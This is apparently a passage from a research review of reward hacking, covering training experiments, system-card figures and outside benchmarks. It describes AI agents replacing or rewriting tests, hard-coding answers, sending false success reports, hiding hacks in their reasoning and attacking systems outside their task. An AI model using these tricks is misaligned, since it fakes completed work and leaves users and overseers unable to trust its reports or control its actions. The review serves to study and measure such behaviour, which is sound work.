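Giving agents access to the grading tests also seems to have led them to skip their own checks. Agents wrote no test files in the 12 runs with access, but wrote at least one in every run without it. Claude ran the supplied tests 35 to 114 times per run, so counting test executions would have made it look extremely careful. The final reports were also unreliable. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had finished a set of reusable components, but it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library.

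Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were correct and the agents didn't tamper with them, but it would count under a definition that covers any high score achieved without the intended work. An outcome reward based on these tests would have scored the runs with dead libraries as highly as those with working ones. The experiment can't show how common the problem is, because it covers only one task and two models, and GPT-5.5 detached the library far more often than Claude did.

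### Why a shortcut rate doesn't reveal the training reward

A model's shortcut rate describes how it responds to a situation. In the prompt experiments, changing the wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems, although its weights, and therefore its training history, stayed the same. Many training histories could produce the same response, so a high shortcut rate doesn't prove that training rewarded cheating.

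A model might learn to special-case tests from code in its pretraining data, from demonstrations, or from reinforcement learning with a leaky verifier. It might also learn a general persistence from well-graded tasks and apply it to badly graded ones. *ImpossibleBench* doesn't investigate the cause and notes only that models from different companies cheat in different ways, which makes it unlikely that scale alone explains the cheating. Suspicious behaviour can also have an innocent origin, as Gemini's deleted test files show.

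A low exploit rate is just as hard to interpret. A developer may have rewarded shortcuts by accident and suppressed them with later training, or the benchmark may be so easy that the agent doesn't resort to them. The benchmarks also count some shortcuts that would have earned no reward. Thaman's benchmark, for example, counts an attempt to forge intermediate files as an exploit even though its grader rejects the files. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behavior that its own verifier rewards. To find out how a reward changes a model's behavior, researchers need to train the model using a verifier with a known weakness and count how often the model exploits that weakness before and after training.

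## Experiments that train agents on exploitable rewards

Researchers who train a model against a flawed verifier usually also grade its work with a stricter program that doesn't affect training. The share of attempts that pass the first grader but fail the second shows how often the model earned its reward without doing the task. According to *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in March 2025 that one of its reasoning models had learned during training to rewrite grading scripts and override test functions. Most later experiments produced similar behaviour, sometimes in nearly every attempt. But some models hardly learned to hack, and the difference seems to depend largely on how easily they found a trick that worked.

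### A grading function the model could replace

*Steering RL Training* describes one of the simplest set-ups. Qwen3-4B had to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. The training program judged each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), but if the model's own code defined a function with that name, the model's version replaced the real one. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention that the model could replace it. In the login example, the equivalent would be letting the patch include its own grading script.

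The researchers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, hacked attempts outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps. On other problems, 79% of the trained models' answers passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% were correct but still included a replacement function. Models trained without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time. Their prompts also left out the function's name, but the untrained model hardly ever hacked even when its prompt included the name, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

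If the reported batch size of 256 counts attempts, the model made about 20,000 of them in its first 80 steps. Even at the starting rate of 0.09%, it would have tried the trick about 18 times by then.

Some of the replacement functions returned immediately without testing anything. Others printed values instead of comparing them, or contained wrong expected values that matched the model's wrong solution. Counting test functions in the logs would have suggested that the model had learned to write tests for 93% of its solutions.

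*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a coding environment of this kind and another built from medical conversations, where part of the reward is for flattering the user. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the flattery reward too, so the effect isn't limited to code.

### When honest work rarely pays

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same kind of access to run_tests() on LeetCode problems. They trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3 for passing every test. They found the same sequence of events in five runs of each model. In comparison runs, the models couldn't replace the tests.

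During roughly the first ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many attempts, but with real assertions that their solutions usually failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly wrote honest solutions, few of which passed. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that couldn't fail, and successful hacks dominated the rest of training.

This is unusually direct evidence of a reward discouraging genuine checks. The early replacements could and did reveal errors, so attempts containing them received little reward, while attempts containing the later ones, which could not reveal errors, received the full reward. The simple model described earlier kept g, the pass rate of a shortcut, fixed. Here g rose during training as the models found a better way to cheat, while their honest pass rate stayed low.

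Wu and Tang then tested whether the shortage of rewards for honest solutions had caused the return to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving tasks honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. The researchers also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. Since the limit changed neither the flaw nor the difficulty of the problems, this is good evidence that the models hacked because they received too little reward for honest solutions.

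### A small share of bad examples

Qwen3-4B had to find its trick by chance, but a model can also be shown one before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues built a task around Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file containing the puzzle and another that tested the answer, and it could rewrite both. It could solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it could reach, or make the test always return true. The training reward depended on the test and on basic formatting. A separate program compared the answer with the original puzzle.

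The researchers first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

They then took models that had resisted hacking and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Every solution had passed the test, but about 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. A filter that keeps only successful attempts, like the one Zhou and colleagues used for computer-use agents, can't remove such examples, because cheating that works counts as success.

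After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, most of them began exploiting the test, some within 100 steps. Hacking reached 80% to 90% of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and exceeded 96% in a final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacked examples, which numbered fewer than 200, and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model's rate of genuine solutions rose to about 78%.

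Other models were less susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. But the smaller sets also contained fewer honest examples, which may have made hacking more likely.

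Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the examples also taught a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been given them, almost always altered the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, changed the target. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

### Documents that describe the hacks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to three hacks. The model's code could end the test program with a success signal before any test failed, return an object that compared as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that reported failures as passes.

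The researchers gave the model descriptions of these hacks, in one version of the experiment by continuing its pretraining on synthetic documents and in another through the prompt. The model learned to hack during the reinforcement learning that followed. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without such help. The experiment therefore shows that reward can strengthen a known hack in realistic environments, but it is weak evidence that the model would have found one unaided. Ordinary pretraining data also contains descriptions of test frameworks and their weaknesses, though presumably in much lower concentrations.

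In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They wrote roughly 70,000 documents about the three hacks, fine-tuned the models on them, and then trained the models on hard programming problems with a variant of GRPO. Comparison runs used the same training with the hacks disabled.

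Fine-tuning on the documents taught the models about the hacks, but they rarely used them in code unless the prompt encouraged it. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the fine-tuned models mentioned one of the specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models needed settings that encouraged more exploration. When the prompt described the hacks instead of the documents, all four models learned to use them under most settings, even though the prompt also told them not to.

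*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three hacks on four more models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The study ran 500 steps of GRPO with a leaky grader and audited the results with a strict one. In the version with documents, every model's pass rate under the leaky grader rose above its pass rate under the strict one. The models differed in which hack they preferred, and the smaller Qwen model started hacking later and did it less. The strict grader was designed to catch the three known hacks, but it still passed some of the two Qwen models' solutions, mainly because these used a fourth hack, hard-coding the answers to its test cases.

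In the version with prompts, Hu and colleagues found that forbidding the hacks delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them. Yudelson and Ivanov added a severe warning against hacking partway through a run, and the hacking rate dropped but soon recovered. A stricter prompt worked far better on GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*, which involved no training. During reinforcement learning, attempts that violate the instruction receive more reward than attempts that comply with it, so training can gradually cancel the instruction's effect.

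### Why some models hardly learned to hack

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt that largely failed. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular comment, while others were hard for the best open coding models of the time. Each problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the verifier's flaw.

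The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. That gap overstated the hacking, because many supposed hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier had missed.

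Models from the same Qwen 3 family did learn to hack in other experiments. The table compares these results with those from *Steering RL Training* and *Countdown-Code*.

| Model | Flaw | Hacked examples seen first | Hacking under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | one replaceable test function | none | 79% after training |
| Qwen3-8B | editable puzzle and test files | none | did not learn to hack |
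| Qwen3-8B | editable puzzle and test files | 1.2% of fine-tuning data | peak of 80–90% |
| Qwen3-4B | editable puzzle and test files | 1.2% of fine-tuning data | below 20% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 26 kinds across about 750 problems | none | very slow growth, if any |

Qwen3-4B learned to hack readily in one environment and resisted in another, so a model's susceptibility isn't fixed. One likely reason is how often the same trick earns a reward. Replacing run_tests() worked on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the model more likely to succeed on the next. In EleutherAI's environment, a trick that fooled one kind of verifier often earned nothing from the others. If the kinds were evenly spread, each would have covered only about 29 problems. The projects also differed in their tasks and training settings, so this comparison can't prove that the frequency of reward caused the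 difference.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another. A fine-tuning experiment supports this. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 kinds of hack, then tested them on the other 13. Both models found about 35% of the new hacks when prompted to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used hacks in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that doesn't generalise has to learn each hack separately, from only a few problems.

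GPT-OSS models failed to learn from documents in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, but Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B to hack using only reinforcement learning, without documents or prompts describing the hacks. They used a wide range of exploitable coding environments and a curriculum that encouraged exploration. Although they had varied the tests in one environment so that no single trick should work everywhere, the model eventually replaced bash, the program that runs command-line instructions, with a dummy that always reported success. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 also learned to hack in some of these environments, but it never discovered a hack in one that GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit. Kimi K2.5 had hacked less often than GPT-OSS-120B before training, and its runs were harder to tune.

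Training a model to have good values beforehand doesn't seem to prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments to train GPT-OSS-20B, including versions that had first gone through several stages of character training. These versions also learned to hack, which the researchers confirmed on *ImpossibleBench* tasks not used in training.

### Eighty production environments

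In Anthropic's much larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model of the same size class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They describe this as a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. The model, which they named Hacker-Opus, learned to hack.

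The researchers compared Hacker-Opus with the checkpoint its training started from. This shows what changed during the run, but not how much of the change came from the flaws in the environments, because Hacker-Opus also received a great deal of further reinforcement learning. Training a second model for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of the additional training. *Steering RL Training* made that kind of comparison, but with a far smaller model and only one flaw.

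### How far the habit spreads

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to hack Countdown puzzles would also cheat on ordinary programming problems. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and showed the models up to three test cases per problem. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed these tests just copied the expected answers or used a naive hard-coded response.

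Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test file, but on HumanEval the models hard-coded answers, so they had learned something broader than a single edit. The judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers' labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Penalising hacks during the puzzle training lowered the figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38% to as little as 15%, which links much of the rise to the reward for hacking.

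Transfer was less consistent in Yudelson and Ivanov's models. They hacked more often than the untrained versions on several new tests, including a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong opponent. In other environments they missed shortcuts that the researchers considered obvious, often because they tried one idea and stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. A slight length penalty during training may also have discouraged the models from exploring.

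Hacks can spread from one model to another without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models, as reference code for different tasks, five passing submissions from an agent that had learned to use the configuration-file hack. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 73.6% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 did so in 0.2%. If a developer later filtered such code with the leaky tests and fine-tuned a model on what passed, the hacks would enter the training data, as o4-mini's did.

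Training on hackable tests can also make a model's account of its work less reliable. Hu and colleagues used a language model to judge the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks in the runs with documents. The two Qwen models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did so in nearly 100%. The reward depended on the format of the reasoning but not its truth, so omitting the hack did not lower a model's reward.

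Golechha and colleagues also compared two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the stronger penalty, the model hacked at about the same rate but more often wrote reasoning that seemed to solve the problem honestly. The penalty may have preserved the appearance of honest reasoning while the reward changed the final code, though two runs are too few to establish this.

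Anthropic's studies report effects well beyond coding tests. Hacker-Opus engaged in serious misconduct in simulations where this could earn it a higher score, but it appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader. Golechha and colleagues found broader misconduct only in some models and evaluations, and Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none. Learning to defeat tests therefore doesn't reliably lead to broader misconduct, and it is unclear which differences in models or training explain the conflicting results.

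### From flawed environments to ordinary training

Reward teaches a model to defeat a check only if the verifier has a flaw, the policy finds it, and the exploit then earns reward repeatedly. Each condition can fail separately. Qwen3-4B did not learn to hack when the flaw was absent. Without hacked examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not start exploiting a flaw that was available throughout training. Phi-4-mini could replace the tests but stopped doing so on easier problems, where honest work earned enough reward. This fits the earlier condition that a shortcut must pass more often than honest work (g > s). But Llama-3.1-8B rarely hacked even after seeing examples, so these conditions make hacking possible without guaranteeing it.

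Deliberately flawed environments can't show how often ordinary training meets these conditions. Researchers choose the flaw, often select hard problems, and may add documents or adjust the settings until hacking appears. Qi and colleagues chose their 80 environments because they were hackable, so their number doesn't measure what share of Anthropic's environments have such flaws. Failed attempts to produce hacking may also be published less often, which would make hacking look easier to produce than it is.

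Exploitable flaws also occur by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on several kinds of task, reports that models in early experiments collected rewards by copying existing solutions. On some tasks the models retrieved the official fix from the project's version history, and on others they copied the missing code from leftover build files or a second source directory. The developers removed these materials and protected the test files. These examples show that a model can find accidental flaws in a normal training project, but not that reward made the behaviour more common, since the models did the same thing in evaluations.

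In an assessment of recent security incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Because developers repair the flaws they notice, an experiment that leaves known flaws in place probably shows more hacking than those flaws would cause in practice. Such an experiment also can't measure how many flaws developers have missed. To estimate that number, a developer could randomly sample environments from an ordinary training run, regrade the attempts with stricter verifiers and human review, and compare the hacking rate at several points during training.

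## Reports on released models by developers and outside evaluators

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. Since 2025, several cards have reported how often a model games tests or misreports its work, and outside evaluators have added their own measurements. Unlike the models in the previous section, these models come from companies that were trying to prevent cheating. The newest models mostly do better than their predecessors on the same tests, but the rates vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in 48.2% of its attempts on one outside benchmark and in fewer than 10% on another.

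### Claude models and impossible tasks in 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains some of the earliest detailed figures. Researchers picked difficult coding problems from the training data, choosing ones where the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended to hard-code answers, and confirmed that each had a reasonable honest solution. They also wrote tasks for Claude Code that resembled ordinary user requests but were impossible because of a faulty test or a missing software package, which they didn't mention to the model. An automated classifier then judged whether each attempt was a hack.

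| Measure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked problems, hacks found by the classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Picked problems, hacks found by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no warning | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a warning | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

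In the warning, Anthropic asked the model for a general solution, told it not to hard-code test cases, and invited it to report a wrong test or an infeasible task. The warning made no difference to Sonnet 3.7's rate but greatly reduced the rates of the two newer models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic first published rates with the warning of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4, then corrected them to 19% and 7%. It kept the original caption, which describes Opus 4 as the more responsive of the two. By the corrected figures, Sonnet 4 was more responsive, since the warning cut its rate by a factor of 7.3 and Opus 4's by a factor of 2.7.

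One of the impossible tasks was to write a function that calculates integrals. Three of its four tests were sound, but the fourth expected about 0.153 when the right answer was about 0.843. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function but failed to identify why the fourth test failed. It then hard-coded the answers to all four tests, although the function already passed the other three. It correctly reported that all tests passed, but listed the special cases as if they were a feature.

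Without the warning, Opus 4 multiplied its correct answer by the ratio needed to match the test's wrong expected value, but added a note that this value looked incorrect. When it had received the warning, it left the function alone and reported the faulty test. It ran the failing test many times in both conditions, and only its response to the result differed.

The two rows on training environments are rare evidence about ordinary training. In one environment, the classifier flagged more than half of Sonnet 3.7's attempts as hacks, so the environment could be hacked and the model often did so. In the other, it flagged 4%. The rates don't show how many flagged attempts earned a reward, which would have strengthened the habit.

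Outside evaluators saw similar behaviour. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted and cheated anyway.

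### Impossible tasks on a screen

A computer-use agent can also face an impossible task, although there may be no test for it to rewrite. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest invoice from a supplier, but the mailbox contains no invoice. An honest agent checks the mailbox and reports that it found nothing. A dishonest agent also checks and finds nothing, but then writes an invoice itself and sends it, so the screen shows a sent message with a plausible attachment, as if the task had succeeded.

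In early 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model was sometimes "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, meaning it took risky actions without asking the user first. Claude Mythos Preview was its successor in these tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives the following rates for the two models on impossible tasks.

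| Model | Coding, no warning | Coding, with a warning | Graphical, neutral prompt | Graphical, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in all four conditions, and the warning reduced its hacking more. On graphical tasks, the warning cut Mythos Preview's rate by about 70%, while Opus 4.6 hacked slightly more often with the warning than without it. That increase has no obvious explanation and may be noise. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts per condition. If that was the sample size, the warning led to only three fewer hacks by Opus 4.6 on coding tasks. Mythos Preview's drop from 37.5% to 20.0% would be a drop from 15 hacks to 8, which could also be chance.

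These rates can't be treated as a continuation of the 2025 series. Opus 4 hacked 51% of its impossible coding tasks and Opus 4.6 hacked 45%, but Anthropic may have changed the tasks or the classifier in between, so the six-point drop could reflect a change in the test's difficulty. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview is safer because both figures come from the same evaluation.

According to *Section 4a*, a companion set of notes, Mythos Preview also matched or exceeded Opus 4.6 on six measures of behaviour in agentic coding, including honesty, on which it scored 10 out of 10 in one condition. An agent can hack a fifth or more of its impossible tasks and still earn a high honesty score if it admits what it did, as Opus 4 did with the faulty integral. The notes also list cases where the model was less open, in which it invented input data, cited sources it hadn't consulted or silently reinterpreted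 problems. A user reading only the final message would think the work was complete in each case.

### False reports of finished work

OpenAI's system cards have focused more on what agents claim. Its models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding tasks. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the earlier models, and found Astra better on nearly every test of this kind.

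The most relevant test measures how often the agent makes misleading statements in its final message after a coding task. The agent might report an action it never completed, a tool it didn't have, a check it never ran, or work supposedly still running in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally need a web search and made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

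OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to draw out dishonesty, and it left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. The test is therefore better for comparing the models than for estimating how often users will encounter false claims. It also counts false claims of verification together with other false claims, so an improvement in the total doesn't guarantee fewer false claims of verification.

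The next release partly regressed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This fault differs from never checking, because an agent that omits a known obstacle has already found the problem, perhaps through a good test, and doesn't tell the user.

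Astra also did well where honest work had almost no chance of success. ExploitGym is a security benchmark in which an agent must break into a target system and retrieve a secret text called a flag. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it captured the real flag in 1.3% of attempts.

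If the earlier reasoning about incentives is right, shortcuts should be most attractive here, because honest attempts nearly always fail. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on planted flags of this kind, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and it treats the result as a test of whether that training carried over. It didn't carry over to every setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited its use more explicitly.

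### Replaying real coding work

To estimate how models behave in ordinary use, which tests designed to tempt them can't show, OpenAI collected 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept each conversation fixed up to a certain point and had both models produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour.

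It raised serious flags, for actions such as deleting cloud data without permission, on 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lesser flags were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical examples of low-severity misbehaviour, but the category also covers other behaviour, so at most about one in seven of Astra's tasks had a lesser flag for a false success claim.

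The possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model stated this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by examining the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the decline in flags could therefore come from reasoning that reveals less. This matters most for false claims, because an agent that ran a test and one that falsely claims it did may send the user identical messages. It matters less for deleted data, which the monitor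 could recognise from the action alone.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tests models for deception. In one of its simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

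### How to score an attempt that cheated

Cheating also distorts measurements of a model's ability. METR summarises that ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Forkast reports that when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had previously evaluated.

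Suppose, for example, that on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, a model passes without cheating in 35% of attempts, passes by cheating in 30% and fails in 35%. If the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as successes, the model passes 65% of the time and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the model passes 35% of the time and its horizon is shorter than eight hours. If the evaluator excludes them, the model passes half of the remaining attempts and its horizon is exactly eight hours.

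None of these choices is clearly right. Counting the cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheated on tasks no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if agents take shortcuts when they are stuck. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, METR did not regard its own figures as robust.

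Comparing two training methods by their pass rates has the same problem. If one method produces more cheating and the benchmark accepts some of it, that method will appear to have taught the agent more.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

In 2026, AISI asked agents afterwards whether they had cheated and found that their answers weren't reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security challenges in which a model must find a flag within a stated scope. It defines cheating as an action outside that scope, or against the rules, that reaches the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. An automated monitor searched the full record of each attempt, and AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

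Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. One challenge was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it, but the model working on it persisted. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

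When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted. AISI says these models may have genuinely misunderstood, which is plausible because the task requires breaking into a computer and only restricts which one. Rewriting a failing test in the login task would be harder to mistake for permitted behavior.

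This result can be reconciled with METR's 2025 observation that models disavow cheating when asked, because a model can condemn a strategy in general and still fail to recognise or admit that it has just used it. For someone supervising a coding agent, whether the agent will admit to cheating matters more than whether it condemns cheating in general, so its assurance that it didn't tamper with the tests still needs checking.

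Reading the agent's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. The models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat. It inferred that training techniques, including alignment training, matter a great deal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes the evidence on capability as mixed, but finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

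### Why CheatBench and Gray Swan give such different rates

Two outside comparisons published late in 2026 cover many of the same model families, but their figures differ widely. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, produced one of them, CheatBench, in September. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua relays an account of it from the Chilean outlet BioBioChile in *Як штучний інтелект вчиться ошукувати систему* ("How artificial intelligence learns to deceive the system"). The benchmark has tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, programming and professional analysis. Each task contains a planted file with a ready-made answer, and the instructions do not explicitly forbid using it.

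Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. Gray Swan (2026) says the tracker's reward-hacking part measures how models exploit weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria without completing the intended task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives rates over 25 scenarios.

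| Developer | CheatBench, September 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra, 48.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, from 5% to 100% by type of task | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 81.5% | Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Google | no figure reported | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

In both sets of results, OpenAI's model has the lowest cheating rate and the Grok models have high rates. But a leading model cheats about half the time in one set and almost never in the other.

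The newer versions may have improved, but that can't explain most of the gap. Gray Swan's announcement also lists GPT-6 Astra among the models with the lowest rates, all between 0.7% and 9.5%. If that label is accurate, the same version that cheated in 48.2% of cases on CheatBench cheated less than a fifth as often in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Temptation is a better explanation. CheatBench tasks are hard, and the answer is in a file that the agent can copy with one command. To exploit a weakness in the scoring, an agent usually has to notice the weakness and work out how to use it, which may take as much effort as doing the task. Agents also seem to cheat on CheatBench at the moment they give up on honest work. In one case, a Claude Opus model designing a protein had failed seven times when it found a file of another agent's results. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, then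 read it a second later.

The lack of an explicit rule in the instructions probably matters too. An agent that finds a useful file in its working folder may assume that the user put it there to help, and not every use of a planted answer is as deliberate as the protein example. Anthropic's 2025 warning cut Sonnet 4's hacking from 51% to 7%. If an explicit rule reduced Astra's rate on CheatBench by the same proportion, it would fall from 48.2% to about 7%, which is within Gray Swan's range. The 2025 reduction was measured on a different model and test, so this calculation shows only that wording alone could produce a gap of this size.

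The definitions of cheating also differ. CheatBench's covers using an answer the agent should have worked out, while Gray Swan's requires the agent to gain a good result without doing the intended task. Suppose an agent solves a problem honestly and then opens the planted file to confirm its answer. CheatBench's definition, read strictly, might count this as cheating, but Gray Swan's would not. In this report's terms, the agent would have carried out a genuine check by illegitimate means.

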